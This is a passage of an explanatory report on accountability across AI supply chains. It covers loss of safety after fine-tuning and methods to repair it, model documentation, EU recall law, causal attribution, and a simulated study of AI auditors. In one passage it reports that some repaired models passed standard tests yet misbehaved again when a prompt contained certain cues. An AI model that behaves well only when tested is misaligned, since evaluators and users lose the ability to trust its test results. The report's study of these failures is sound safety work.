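Another approach is to limit the fine-tuning itself. SafeLoRA, an earlier method that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training to find the direction in which they changed. If a LoRA update points too far from that direction, SafeLoRA adjusts the update to bring it closer.

| Repair | Study | Harmful answers before fine-tuning, after it, and after repair (per cent) | Cost |
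|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGene adapter, five models | Wang, Kou and colleagues | 32.2, 39.9, 28.4 | Task accuracy unchanged, but each model design needs its own adapter |
| Retrained neurons, ten models | *NeST* | 44.5, 53.8, 0.8 | Some extra training for every version |
| Ten safety examples, one Llama model | Guo and colleagues | 0, 59.6, 0 | Usually small, but one reading score fell by 10.6 points in a repair after longer fine-tuning |
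| SafeLoRA, Llama 3.2 1B on science questions | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 9.4, 10.8, 6.0 | Task accuracy fell from 55.4 to 46.3 per cent |

The rows come from different tests, so they do not show which repair is best. All four repairs, each measured by its own test, left the model at least as safe as it was before fine-tuning. The result for *NeST* is so far below the original rate that a buyer should ask whether the model now refuses harmless requests too.

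A repair that works on one model may fail on another. SafeLoRA made Qwen3 4B safer and more accurate on maths problems, but it made Qwen3 8B less safe and less accurate on science questions. Han and Takahashi's patch, which they extract once from an official chat model and add to its fine-tunes, raised the Llama group's safety score by about 8.5 points with little effect on its other scores. On Qwen, gains in safety more often came with a loss of ability or of willingness to answer harmless requests.

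Repairs can also hide a fault. Domingues and colleagues cite work on emergent misalignment in which some repaired models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt contained certain cues. A repair changes the model again, so B should test the repaired version as carefully as the first, including on questions that resemble the training data.

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can act earlier. In Hu, Huang and colleagues' *GradShield* (2026), the provider fine-tunes the model on the customer's data and tests it. If the model fails, the provider estimates how much each example weakens safety, removes the worst ones and tries again. If no version is both safe and useful enough, the provider rejects the job. This method kept the rate of harmful answers below 6 per cent, and scoring the examples takes about as much computation as one extra pass of training.

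The provider in this scheme can stop a bad model before it reaches the customer, as Ford's inspector could stop a bad part at the piston bench. But the scheme needs a reliable safety test, which the Canadian results suggest is hard to find. Hu and colleagues also tested the scheme on data they had mixed with harmful examples. It may do less for a customer like B, whose examples are all harmless, because Guo and colleagues found that even the least suspicious examples can weaken refusals.

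### When to test again

The same survey recommends testing a model against a stable set of questions after any fine-tuning or adapter update. Companies don't need to repeat every test after every small change, and few could. A change to the weights can affect any answer, so it requires retesting both safety and performance on the task. If D changes only its software, the weights stay the same, and D can concentrate on what the finished app does with real records.

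| Change | Who knows about it first | Who should test, and what |
|---|---|---|
| A releases a new base model and B adopts it | A | B tests its new fine-tuned version, including for A's known faults |
| B fine-tunes again, even on the same data | B | B or C compares the new version with A's original |
| B compresses or repairs its model | B | B or C tests the exact version that B will sell |
| D changes the instructions, settings, documents or tools | D | D tests the finished app |
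| A or B updates a model behind an API | A or B | Whoever makes the update tests the model, and D tests the app before patients use it |

A can't test every version that others make from its base model. B is best placed to examine the fine-tuned model, especially if it holds the weights, and it can stop a bad version before anyone else receives it. C can repeat its earlier test with little effort if B has not seen the questions. D should repeat its own test of the finished app after every change in the table that reaches its patients.

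That depends on D knowing about the change. Without notice, D would have to keep checking. Suppose D tests the app with 50 new dose questions every day, and an unannounced update makes the model wrong 5 per cent of the time. D would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one error on the first day. If the update made the model wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the chance would be about 40 per cent on the first day and 97 per cent within a week. But by the end of that week, an app that answers 10,000 dose questions a month would have given patients about 23 wrong answers.

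## Records, repair and recall across companies

Company D needs the records that come with a model to find out when something upstream has changed, so that it can retest its app in time, and to know whom to ask for a repair.

| Record | What it is | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A document about one model | What the publisher says about its uses, limits and tests | Whether this is true and complete |
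| System card | A similar, usually longer document about a finished system | How the company tested the model with its filters and other software | How it will behave inside a customer's product |
| Hash | A short code computed from a file | Whether two files are identical | Who made the file |
| Signature | A code computed from the hash with a secret key | Who issued the file, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the model is any good |
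| AI bill of materials | A parts list that software can read | Which models, datasets and licences the publisher declared | Anything the publisher did not declare |
| Lineage record | A history of the base model, the data and the changes | Where a model came from | What each change did to its behaviour |

### Cards and parts lists

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found cards for 498. About three-quarters of the models had some information on safety, but this count seems to be based on keywords. The safety sections often contained only general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", with nothing about how anyone had tested it or when it had failed. Such a warning would be true of B's medication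 model but would not help D, who would have found it far more useful to read that C had tested only weights in kilograms.

Less popular models have thinner records. Many have no model card, and half of the cards that Laufer and colleagues counted had 238 words or fewer. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) found that more than 31 per cent of models for software work had no card. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards and found that over 90 per cent described the model's architecture and test scores, but only about 60 per cent named unsuitable uses.

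The card of a fine-tuned model often extends its parent's card, as *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes. This saves work but can mislead. If company B fine-tunes company A's model and copies A's safety scores into its own card, the card reports test results for A's original model rather than the fine-tuned version B sells.

Companies that sell access to the most advanced models usually publish system cards with their main releases. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores such companies on what they disclose, gave its lowest marks for the early stages of production. No company disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a buyer can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or questions the model saw in training.

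An AI bill of materials puts some of the same information into fixed fields that software can search. It is modelled on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that companies use to find which of their products contain a faulty one. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads.

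The required fields were always filled in, but they held little more than the basic structure and the model's identity. Model-card information, including known limitations, was thin or missing. The tool could collect only what publishers had already written. Because the researchers made the bills of materials themselves, the study measures how much information is available to list, not how many companies issue them.

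Lineage records can miss less visible influences on a model. Publishers on Hugging Face can name the base model they started from, but Chae and colleagues point out that a model can also learn from text another model wrote, or from another model's judgments of its answers. Developers rarely disclose this in a standard way. Suppose B's pharmacists had used a third company's model to draft extra practice questions. If that model confused pounds with kilograms, the error could enter B's model even though A's was sound, and a family tree would show only A as a possible source. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that lists such influences and reports how the model behaved in tests.

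### Proof of origin and proof of quality

Changing a single weight changes the file's hash, so B can detect a damaged or altered copy by comparing the hash of its download with the one A published. This doesn't help if an impostor published both the file and the hash. A signature solves that problem, because A computes it with a private key that only A holds and B checks it with the matching public key.

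If the signature is valid, and nobody has stolen A's key, B has the file that A issued. B still doesn't know whether the file is safe, because A can sign a model that misreads pounds. The Arsenal's officials labelled rope by grade after testing it, so a captain could learn the rope's quality from its label, which a buyer can't do with a model's signature.

C could supply part of what is missing by including the model's hash in a signed test report. Anyone with the file could then check that C had tested this exact version, not a full-size one that B compressed afterwards. D would still have to judge whether C had run the right tests.

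Once B fine-tunes the weights, A's signature no longer matches the file. B has to sign the new version, and D has to trust B's claim that it started from A's model. B can partly avoid this by using LoRA, which leaves A's file unchanged, and signing its own addition as a second file. Anyone with both files can then confirm which base model B used.

Some tools record the training itself. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which produces a signed bill of materials while a model trains, and AICert, which uses hardware to tie a model to its training settings and hashes of its data. Such records could prove that B trained on a particular file of questions and answers, but not that the pharmacists' answers were right.

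The Hugging Face surveys measure documentation, so they do not show how common signed weights are. Signing would do little for D, which uses B's model through an API and never receives a file to check. B can tell D which version is running, but D has to trust B.

### The accountability horizon

A company usually knows its own suppliers and customers, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but little about anyone further away. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the limit of this knowledge the "accountability horizon". Assessing the risk properly requires A's knowledge of the model and D's knowledge of the patients, and no company in the chain has both.

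*Position is Power* (2025) gives an example from a model's standing instructions. Every company in a chain can add to them, but each sees only its own additions. B might tell the model to give all weights in kilograms, while D tells it to copy the weight exactly as it appears in the record. Both instructions are sensible, but a model that tried to follow both might write "26 kg".

Even with a better model card, D would still need to know which companies supply B. D could ask B to name its base model and the company that hosts it. This would show D one more step of the supply chain, but the answer would go out of date whenever B changed suppliers. Outsiders have few other sources to consult. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* describes the documentation of who depends on whom as relatively underdeveloped.

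### What EU law makes a developer disclose

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that intend to build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The provider must keep this information up to date. The rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, also protects trade secrets and confidential business information.

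The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents. They include the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, size and licence, the acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs, the tools needed to integrate the model and, where applicable, the type and origin of the data. They do not include test results or known faults. A must record its test results, but for the authorities, who can ask to see them. B could argue that trouble with pounds is a limitation that A has to explain. That seems a fair reading of the general duty, but nothing in the list would prompt a company to mention it.

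The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more practical. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which reproduces the text, signatories publish contact details for companies that build on their models. They answer requests for necessary information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional, and keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after the model's release. A company that modifies a model and counts as the provider of its own version has to document only what it changed. Although 14 days is quick for a legal duty, it is slow for a dangerous fault, because D's app would answer more than 4,500 questions about doses in that time.

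A might owe B none of this. A developer does not have to document a model for other companies if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. A published its weights, so whether it is exempt would depend on its licence. The exemption spares small developers and volunteers some paperwork, but it also covers many of the models that a small modifier is most likely to choose.

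The duties began on 2 August 2025. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported that the Commission could enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones. Some important suppliers, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not signed the code by January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. They still have to obey the Act, but a company that modifies Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen can't hold the supplier to the code's 14-day deadline.

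### When a fault crosses several companies

A company that knows about a fault may still be unable to fix it. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that let other industries isolate and correct failures. A product is modular if someone can replace one part without disturbing the rest, and it has redundancy if a spare or a second supplier is ready. A mechanic could replace a Model T's piston with another of the same weight class. But B would lose its fine-tuning if it replaced A's model, and D may have written its instructions to suit the quirks of B's version.

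The researchers used existing datasets and information about companies and their products to sort the participants in AI supply chains by role. They then distinguished four responses to harm. Recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. Each response has to be achievable, and the companies it depends on have to agree to take part or be compelled to.

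In a hypothetical case, a supplier updates the speech-to-text model that hospitals use to write doctors' dictation into patients' records. The new version is better overall but makes more mistakes with a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. Another company's model reads the records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its estimates get worse although its maker has changed nothing. Doctors respond more slowly to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis model. Its maker may not know that the speech-to-text supplier exists.

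The response to a fault depends on who owns each part of the chain. If one firm owns the whole chain, it can compare versions and repair the fault, but it has little reason to admit the fault, and the hospital can't easily reject one part of the package. Hopkins and colleagues compare this arrangement to the American car industry of the mid-twentieth century. If one firm makes all the models but a separate company runs the records system, that company can watch both the models and their effects, and may be able to press for a repair. If every part comes from a different firm, the hospital can switch to another sepsis model most easily, but the new model may read the same faulty transcripts.

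Hopkins and colleagues argue from an invented case. They conducted no interviews, surveys or fieldwork, so they can't show how often companies get stuck in this way. Their claim about modularity also seems too strong for some faults, since D could isolate a problem with units by converting every weight to kilograms before passing it to the model. They are more convincing on the limits of switching suppliers. D might pay for a new contract and get the same wrong dose if it left B for a competitor that had also fine-tuned A's model.

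### Recalling a base model

Suppose A discovers, a year after release, that its base model often treats pounds as kilograms. A must first work out which versions have the fault. It can then publish their hashes, along with a few questions that reveal the problem, and replace the files on its own page. Other people may have uploaded copies elsewhere, and A can only ask them to replace those.

A then has to find the companies that built on the model. It can search Hugging Face for models that name it as their base, and it could search bills of materials if enough companies published them. There may be many such companies. The study that traced 98,436 models to 161 base models found an average of about 610 descendants per base. A might not find B, because B sells access through an API and may never have said publicly whose model it used. A would then have to publish a warning and hope that B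 saw it.

Warnings can also get lost further down the chain. If each company passes on nine warnings out of ten, 81 per cent reach companies two steps away and 73 per cent reach those three steps away.

When B hears of the fault, it should try A's questions on its own version, since fine-tuning may have removed the problem or made it worse. If the fault is there, B can train its current model further on examples in pounds, or repeat its fine-tuning on A's corrected base. It may need to repeat the fine-tuning because even a LoRA addition may not work properly on a base it was not trained for. Both repairs produce a new model, which C and D need to test.

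A can't make B do any of this. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4 per cent of the 500 models had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let others use and change a model with few restrictions. A could write a licence that required B to register an address and act on safety warnings, but some modifiers would probably choose a competitor's model with fewer conditions.

The handover from B to D is easier to reverse because B hosts its model. B knows who its customers are and can switch off the faulty version for all of them at once. B can also replace that version without asking them, as the speech-to-text supplier did in the hospital case, so a bad repair would also reach every customer at once. D should therefore stop the app from answering questions about doses until it has tested the new version on its own patient records. Afterwards, D has to find the patients who received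 wrong answers, which it can do only if it logged each answer and the model version that produced it.

The law on recalls fits hosted systems better than downloaded weights. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines recall to include disabling an AI system as well as returning it to its provider. Under the Commission's *Article 20*, the provider of a high-risk system that may break the EU AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. These duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 20*.

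That rule covers finished systems, not base models. *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Company A could comply the same day by taking down its weights, but the copy on Company B's computers would still work.

A public register would make it easier to find the companies concerned. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose one that ties each AI system to a legally responsible person and provides a way to revoke the system's authority to act. If such a register listed B's product along with its base model, A could warn B directly. Companies that stayed off the register would be as hard to find as before.

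### Secrecy, cost and unread paperwork

To avoid a wrong dose, D needs to know which version it has, what its suppliers tested and which faults they have found. Little of that would help a competitor, and D doesn't need A's data or training methods. Developers still object that good records would give away trade secrets, and Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason that knowledge of risks does not reach users. Developers facing copyright lawsuits have a further reason to say little about their training data. But companies differ too much in how much they disclose for secrecy to be unavoidable. In every large category of information about the early stages of production, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave at least one company 0 per cent and another 90 per cent.

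The extra work is a stronger objection for a firm like B, which may have no one to spare for documentation. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, and 87 said their organisations already recorded information about those systems automatically. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was for the better. The sample came from an online recruitment service and covered many kinds of software, so it may not represent small AI firms. Still, the survey suggests that much of the work is selecting and sharing records that companies already keep.

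Software can do some of that work. Erfan and colleagues generated their lists automatically, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* describes how to reorganise existing cards with a language model. Neither method can supply a fact that nobody recorded. If C's report doesn't give the units in its test questions, a language model asked to fill them in might invent them, which would be worse than leaving a blank.

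The hardest objection to answer is that people will ignore or falsify the records. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 people said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of information to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. A signature would not prevent falsification, because a company can sign a false record. But if the customer held a dated and signed copy, it would be harder to alter the record later without anyone noticing.

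Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, a model's popularity had almost no connection with how much its card said about safety and similar matters. *Learning From the Best* (2026) linked popularity to other features of the documentation, such as length and code examples. Of 18 popular cards that the researchers read closely, 17 included code, but only 12 discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. Users seem to value instructions for running a model, and developers gain few downloads by describing its faults.

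Records that software can check would depend less on people having the patience to check them by hand. If A published a list of withdrawn versions, B's servers could compare their files with it every day, and B's API could report any match to D. D's app could then stop answering questions about doses until a staff member had looked into the match.

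## Finding the stage that caused a defect

With good records, company D could identify which version of B's model produced the answer of 390 milligrams and which base model that version came from, but not why the answer was wrong. The fault could lie in A's base model, B's examples, C's narrow test or D's software, and each company could blame another.

Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) named this difficulty the problem of many hands. Thompson was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person had helped to cause the outcome and whether they had done so willingly.

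Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, sets out the four levels at which she saw the problem: nobody in a company makes every decision about a program; separate groups, some of them working elsewhere, write its parts; programs depend on other programs; and the fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning makes this worse, because a company can now add a pre-trained model to its product as a single component, although many people made that model too.

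Nissenbaum adopted the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. When many people are involved, it is hard to see who caused the harm. Cooper and colleagues describe how companies can also obscure the fault by treating errors as "bugs" that nobody could have prevented. Every model makes some mistakes, so B could say that an occasional wrong dose is to be expected. B's explanation would sound reasonable if C had measured 99 per cent accuracy, even if all the remaining errors had one cause that B could have fixed.

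Others are more hopeful. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think people are too quick to conclude that individual responsibility must fall short when people act together. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm back through pre-trained models as a solvable technical problem. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that a cause can be hard to find because the question is too broad. For example, "Who dropped the word 'pounds'?" probably has a single answer, while "Who harmed the child?" may not.

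### Someone else's job

The people best placed to find the stage that caused a defect may not think it is their job. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The interviewees agreed that AI could do harm, but many thought that dealing with that harm was someone else's job, usually elsewhere in the chain.

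Participants held different people responsible depending on where they worked. A researcher with a general method for improving models could not think of any misuse specific to it. Another participant compared such work to making the machine that makes the pipe that somebody else turns into a gun barrel. An engineer who had built a translation demonstration from existing components did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, and thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality services to defence clients was much closer to the users, but he was glad to have programme managers as a buffer between the users and the engineers.

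A, B and D could easily give the same answers after the overdose, and none would be absurd. A's engineers made a general-purpose model and had never heard of D. B's engineers assumed that D knew how its clinics recorded weights, while D assumed that a company selling a medication model had thought about units.

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, which lets engineers work on one part of a program without understanding the rest. Modularity makes work easier to divide, as Ford did when one man put in the bolt and another put on the nut. But the engineers also tended to treat the effects of their work as outside their module. Some reasons were more ordinary. One man said his normal week included no time for such questions, and another team had a contractor write its first model card.

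The interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. Widder and Nafus found participants through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid services and referrals, and all but one were men. They also met people who did act. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system that identifies people. Another team disliked a project to track garment workers and kept putting it off until the client gave up.

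They suggest three ways forward. Companies could keep their modules but add what they know to a model card as the model moves along. They could strengthen the links between modules, for instance by having customers question suppliers and put the answers into contracts. Or they could give up modularity and build software with the people it affects. One American health project met with community health workers weekly for 19 months, then less often for another six, to produce a patient intake form. Few companies would pay for that, though a nurse at B's meetings might well have mentioned pounds. It would be easier for D to ask B which units it had tested, and refuse to sign until B answered.

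### Two tests of cause

Even if everyone cooperates, it may be unclear what counts as the cause. A common test is but-for causation. Under this test, a company's mistake caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without the mistake. Open Casebook calls the test good enough for most purposes.

Suppose that A's base model converts pounds correctly when it writes out its working, but often fails when it doesn't. B's pharmacists wrote short example answers, so the fine-tuned model no longer shows its working. Either a better base model or longer examples would have prevented the errors, so both companies' contributions are causes under the but-for test.

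Now suppose that A's model always treats pounds as kilograms, and that B's examples would have taught any model to do the same. Correcting only A's model or only B's examples would still have left the dose wrong, so the but-for test clears both companies even though both were at fault. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) illustrates this with a firing squad in which Alice and Cynthia hit Ben at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot was necessary for his death, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody killed him. According to Open Casebook, the law tends not to let both wrongdoers off in such cases.

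The Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperation, avoids that result. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, use it to measure how much each wrongdoer contributed. To calculate it, list every order in which the contributions could have been added, and see how much each one changes the outcome when its turn comes. A contributor's share is the average of those changes:

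shareᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here *n* is the number of contributors, and the sum covers all *n*! possible orders. *P* is the group before contributor *i* in a given order. The value *v* of a group is 1 if its contributions are enough to produce the harm, and 0 otherwise.

When the harm needs both A's weakness and B's short answers, they can be added in two orders. Whichever is added second completes the harm, so each company completes it in one of the two orders and has a share of 1/2. If D's contribution is also necessary, because D sends weights in pounds when it could have converted them, there are six orders. The harm appears only when the last of the three is added, and each company comes last in two orders, so each has a share of 2/6, or 1/3.

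If either A's fault or B's would have been enough, whichever comes first in the ordering produces the harm, so each again has a share of 1/2. The Shapley shares are therefore the same in both situations, whereas under the but-for test, A and B are both to blame if both faults were needed, and neither is if either fault was enough.

Shares are not always equal. If B's training and D's instruction to answer in one sentence would each have been enough to stop the model from showing its working, the harm needs A's weakness and at least one of the other two. A completes the harm in the four of six possible orders where it does not come first, so its share is 4/6. B and D have 1/6 each.

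*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) compares how well different tests of causation encourage people to take care. The but-for test can lead to inefficient behaviour. When the injurers act at the same time, the Shapley value and the NESS test give the best incentives. The NESS test counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. The paper finds the Shapley value more satisfactory overall. Companies in an AI chain act one after another, though, so the result for simultaneous action may not apply to them.

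### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

A Shapley share depends on who counts as a contributor. If B had hired another firm for part of the fine-tuning, and both parts were necessary, there would be four contributors instead of three. A's share would fall from a third to a quarter, even though A had done the same work. It is also unclear whether to count C, since its test did not put the error into the model, but a better test would have stopped the model from reaching patients.

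A share of the cause also doesn't measure blame. If D sent pounds because B had told it that the model accepted them, D would still have a third of the cause but deserve little of the blame, and B would deserve more than a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez follow an American restatement of the law that divides harm first by causation and then by responsibility. They represent the two steps with a weighted version of the Shapley value, which can give unequal shares to equally necessary contributors.

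All these calculations assume that somebody knows what would have happened without each contribution. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which one company supplies data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it, and concludes that each company's causal share is difficult to prove. A company would need to run an experiment to measure these shares.

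### Swapping one stage at a time

A mechanic who suspects a car's magneto can fit another one and try the engine again. Similarly, an AI company can replace one stage and rerun the same failing case.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. An AI agent handles customers' complaints, and an outside model checks its conversations for failures. Where feasible, the system replays a confirmed failure while changing the agent's model, written procedures and software tools independently. It looks for the earliest fault, so if a tool gave the model false information, the case goes to the people who maintain the tool, even if the model also made mistakes later. If replay can't isolate a cause, the case keeps a "multi-cause or unknown" label.

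This caution matters because training the model on a tool's faults would teach it to work around a broken tool that someone should fix. Meituan controls the model, the procedures and the tools, but no single company in the medication chain could make all the swaps.

| Swap | What a correct dose would suggest | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Send the weight, with its unit, straight to B's API | D's software lost or changed the unit | D |
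| Remove D's standing instructions | The instructions contributed | D |
| Use A's original model instead of B's | B's fine-tuning contributed | Anyone who can run A's published weights |
| Repeat the fine-tuning with some examples in pounds | B's choice of examples contributed | B |
| Repeat the fine-tuning on a different base model | A's model contributed | B |

Each swap needs several runs, because a model's answers vary. If the app gets this dose wrong 30 per cent of the time, one correct answer after a swap is weak evidence that the swap fixed the defect, because the app had a 70 per cent chance of being right anyway. Ten correct answers in a row would be much better evidence, because they would occur only about 3 per cent of the time if the swap had changed nothing.

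Replacing one stage at a time can also miss a cause. If A's fault and B's fault are each enough to make the dose wrong, replacing only one company's stage leaves it wrong, and both companies appear innocent. The tester also has to replace both stages together. With *n* stages, there are 2ⁿ combinations of original and replacement, so three stages have eight.

A tester who has results for every combination can calculate Shapley shares from the failure rates. Suppose the dose is wrong in 2 per cent of runs when both stages are sound, 10 per cent with only A's fault, 20 per cent with only B's, and 90 per cent with both. A's fault adds 8 percentage points when B is sound and 70 when B is faulty, so its share is the average, 39. B's fault adds 18 points when A is sound and 80 when A is faulty, so its share is 49. The two shares add up to the whole rise of 88 points, most of which occurs only when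 both faults are present.

The runs take little compute, but access to the necessary models and records is harder to get. D must have logged the exact question, the patient's record, the instructions, the settings and the model version. B must have kept that version, along with the examples and settings it used for training. B should repeat each fine-tuning run several times, since the result also depends on the random seed.

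The choice of replacement also affects the result. A's original model has had no training on medication, so it might get the dose wrong for a reason unrelated to the defect. A company that wanted a particular result could probably find a replacement that produced it, so A, B and D should agree on the swaps before anyone runs them.

### Inside the training

Only A can investigate the stages of its own training. It could retrain the model with one stage missing, but pre-training can take months. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate the result without retraining. They define the effect of a stage as

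effect = score of the finished model − score it would have had without that stage

One method saves the details of every weight update during training. It then estimates how the effect of each update would have carried through all the later ones, and adds up the effects for the stage being examined.

Zhang and colleagues checked the method by retraining small models without the stage in question. For handwritten digits, the average correlation between the estimated and real effects was about 0.95. For a model that classified online comments as toxic or not, it was between 0.86 and 0.98 for three stages. For photographs of faces, it was only 0.55 for the earliest stage and 0.84 for the latest. The method also helped to find the source of an unwanted association between blonde hair and gender in the face model. Retraining the model without the two stages that contributed most weakened the association.

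The possible error grows exponentially with the number of updates that follow a stage, so it is largest for A's pre-training, which comes first. The method also needs records that a company must start keeping before it knows of any defect, and Zhang and colleagues say its use on large models is still an open question. They found it less effective at identifying poisoned examples that an attacker had spread evenly through the training. They recommend using the scores to choose which stages to inspect, not as a remedy.

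A high score can't prove fault. Comparing the model with one that never had B's fine-tuning is not very fair to B, because without that fine-tuning there would be no medication product. A fairer comparison would be with a model fine-tuned by a careful modifier.

If a developer has saved copies of its model during training, an investigator can use a simpler method and run the failing case on each copy. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) did this with Olmo 3 7B Think, an open model. It took instructions that an early version had failed to follow and tested them on 12 later versions. The model's preference for the wrong word weakened steadily, most of all during fine-tuning on example answers. Some improvement was to be expected, because the cases were chosen from the early version's failures. An investigator of the overdose would instead look for the point at which the dose went from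 correct to wrong. D could ask A to run this test without asking for the saved copies.

### When the auditor has only reports

After a real failure, D might get no swaps, only a report from each company on what it had seen and whom it suspected. D could give these reports to an auditor, perhaps an AI model. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested this in a simulated chain of six steps: certifying raw material, manufacturing, inspection, freight, and receipt by a distributor and a shop. An AI agent handled each step, saw only what its own company was supposed to see, and filed a report.

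Arslan built 480 cases and planted one defect in each, with the defects spread equally over the first five steps. Each defect was either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Every case also had a matching version without the defect. Arslan ran both versions under 12 conditions, five times each, for a total of 345,600 requests to each of the two models used as agents, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

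The experiment was meant to test something close to the problem of many hands. Some agents read that they were individually responsible for raising problems, and others read that everyone shared the responsibility. One, three or six companies ran the six steps. Arslan had publicly registered a prediction that shared responsibility would do more damage as the number of companies rose, beyond any effect of similar wording about documentation. The results did not support this prediction. The estimated effect was +1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini and −1.3 for Claude, and both uncertainty ranges included zero.

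In an unregistered analysis, agents with individual responsibility were slightly better at telling defective cases from clean ones, by about 4 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 6 for Claude. The gap did not grow with the number of companies, and for GPT-4.1 mini it depended on the wording.

The more important result came from the auditor, a separate model that had to name the step where the defect began. When the agents were GPT-4.1 mini, none of them named the true origin in 59.5 per cent of episodes. The auditor found it in 4.1 per cent of these episodes when it read the filed reports, and in 60.3 per cent when it read the raw documents. Guessing among the five possible steps would have scored 20 per cent, and always naming the same step could have scored 31 per cent. The auditor did much worse than chance with the reports because it usually accepted one of the agents' wrong suggestions.

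Each agent that raised an alarm had reported its observations and included a line naming the step it suspected. Arslan deleted only that line and gave the reports to the same auditor again.

| Model used for the agents | Had any agent named the true origin? | Auditor correct with the suspicion stated (per cent) | Auditor correct with it deleted (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1 | 45.2 |
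| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7 | 35.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6 | 71.6 |

Deleting the agents' suspicion helped the auditor much more when the suspicion was wrong than it hurt when the suspicion was right. On these figures, deletion improves overall accuracy if the agents miss the true origin in more than about a quarter of cases. The Claude agents missed it in 27 per cent, close to that threshold, and deletion barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy on their reports.

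Deletion did not solve the whole problem either. When no agent had named the true origin of the defect, the auditor still did better with the raw documents than with the shortened reports, so the reports had probably lost other useful evidence too.

The auditor was no better at clearing innocent companies. In 7,996 clean episodes where no agent raised an alarm, it accused nobody. When an agent had raised a false alarm, it accused an innocent company 34.4 per cent of the time with the GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6 per cent with the Claude agents. In both situations it mostly repeated what the agents had reported.

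### How far the result goes

Arslan repeated the deletion with other auditors. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, accuracy rose by 8.5 to 39 points when the agents' suspicions were wrong. In a simulated software chain, it rose by 48 and 61 points when the suspicions were wrong and did not clearly fall when they were right. The evidence that wrong suspicions reduce accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that deleting correct ones does.

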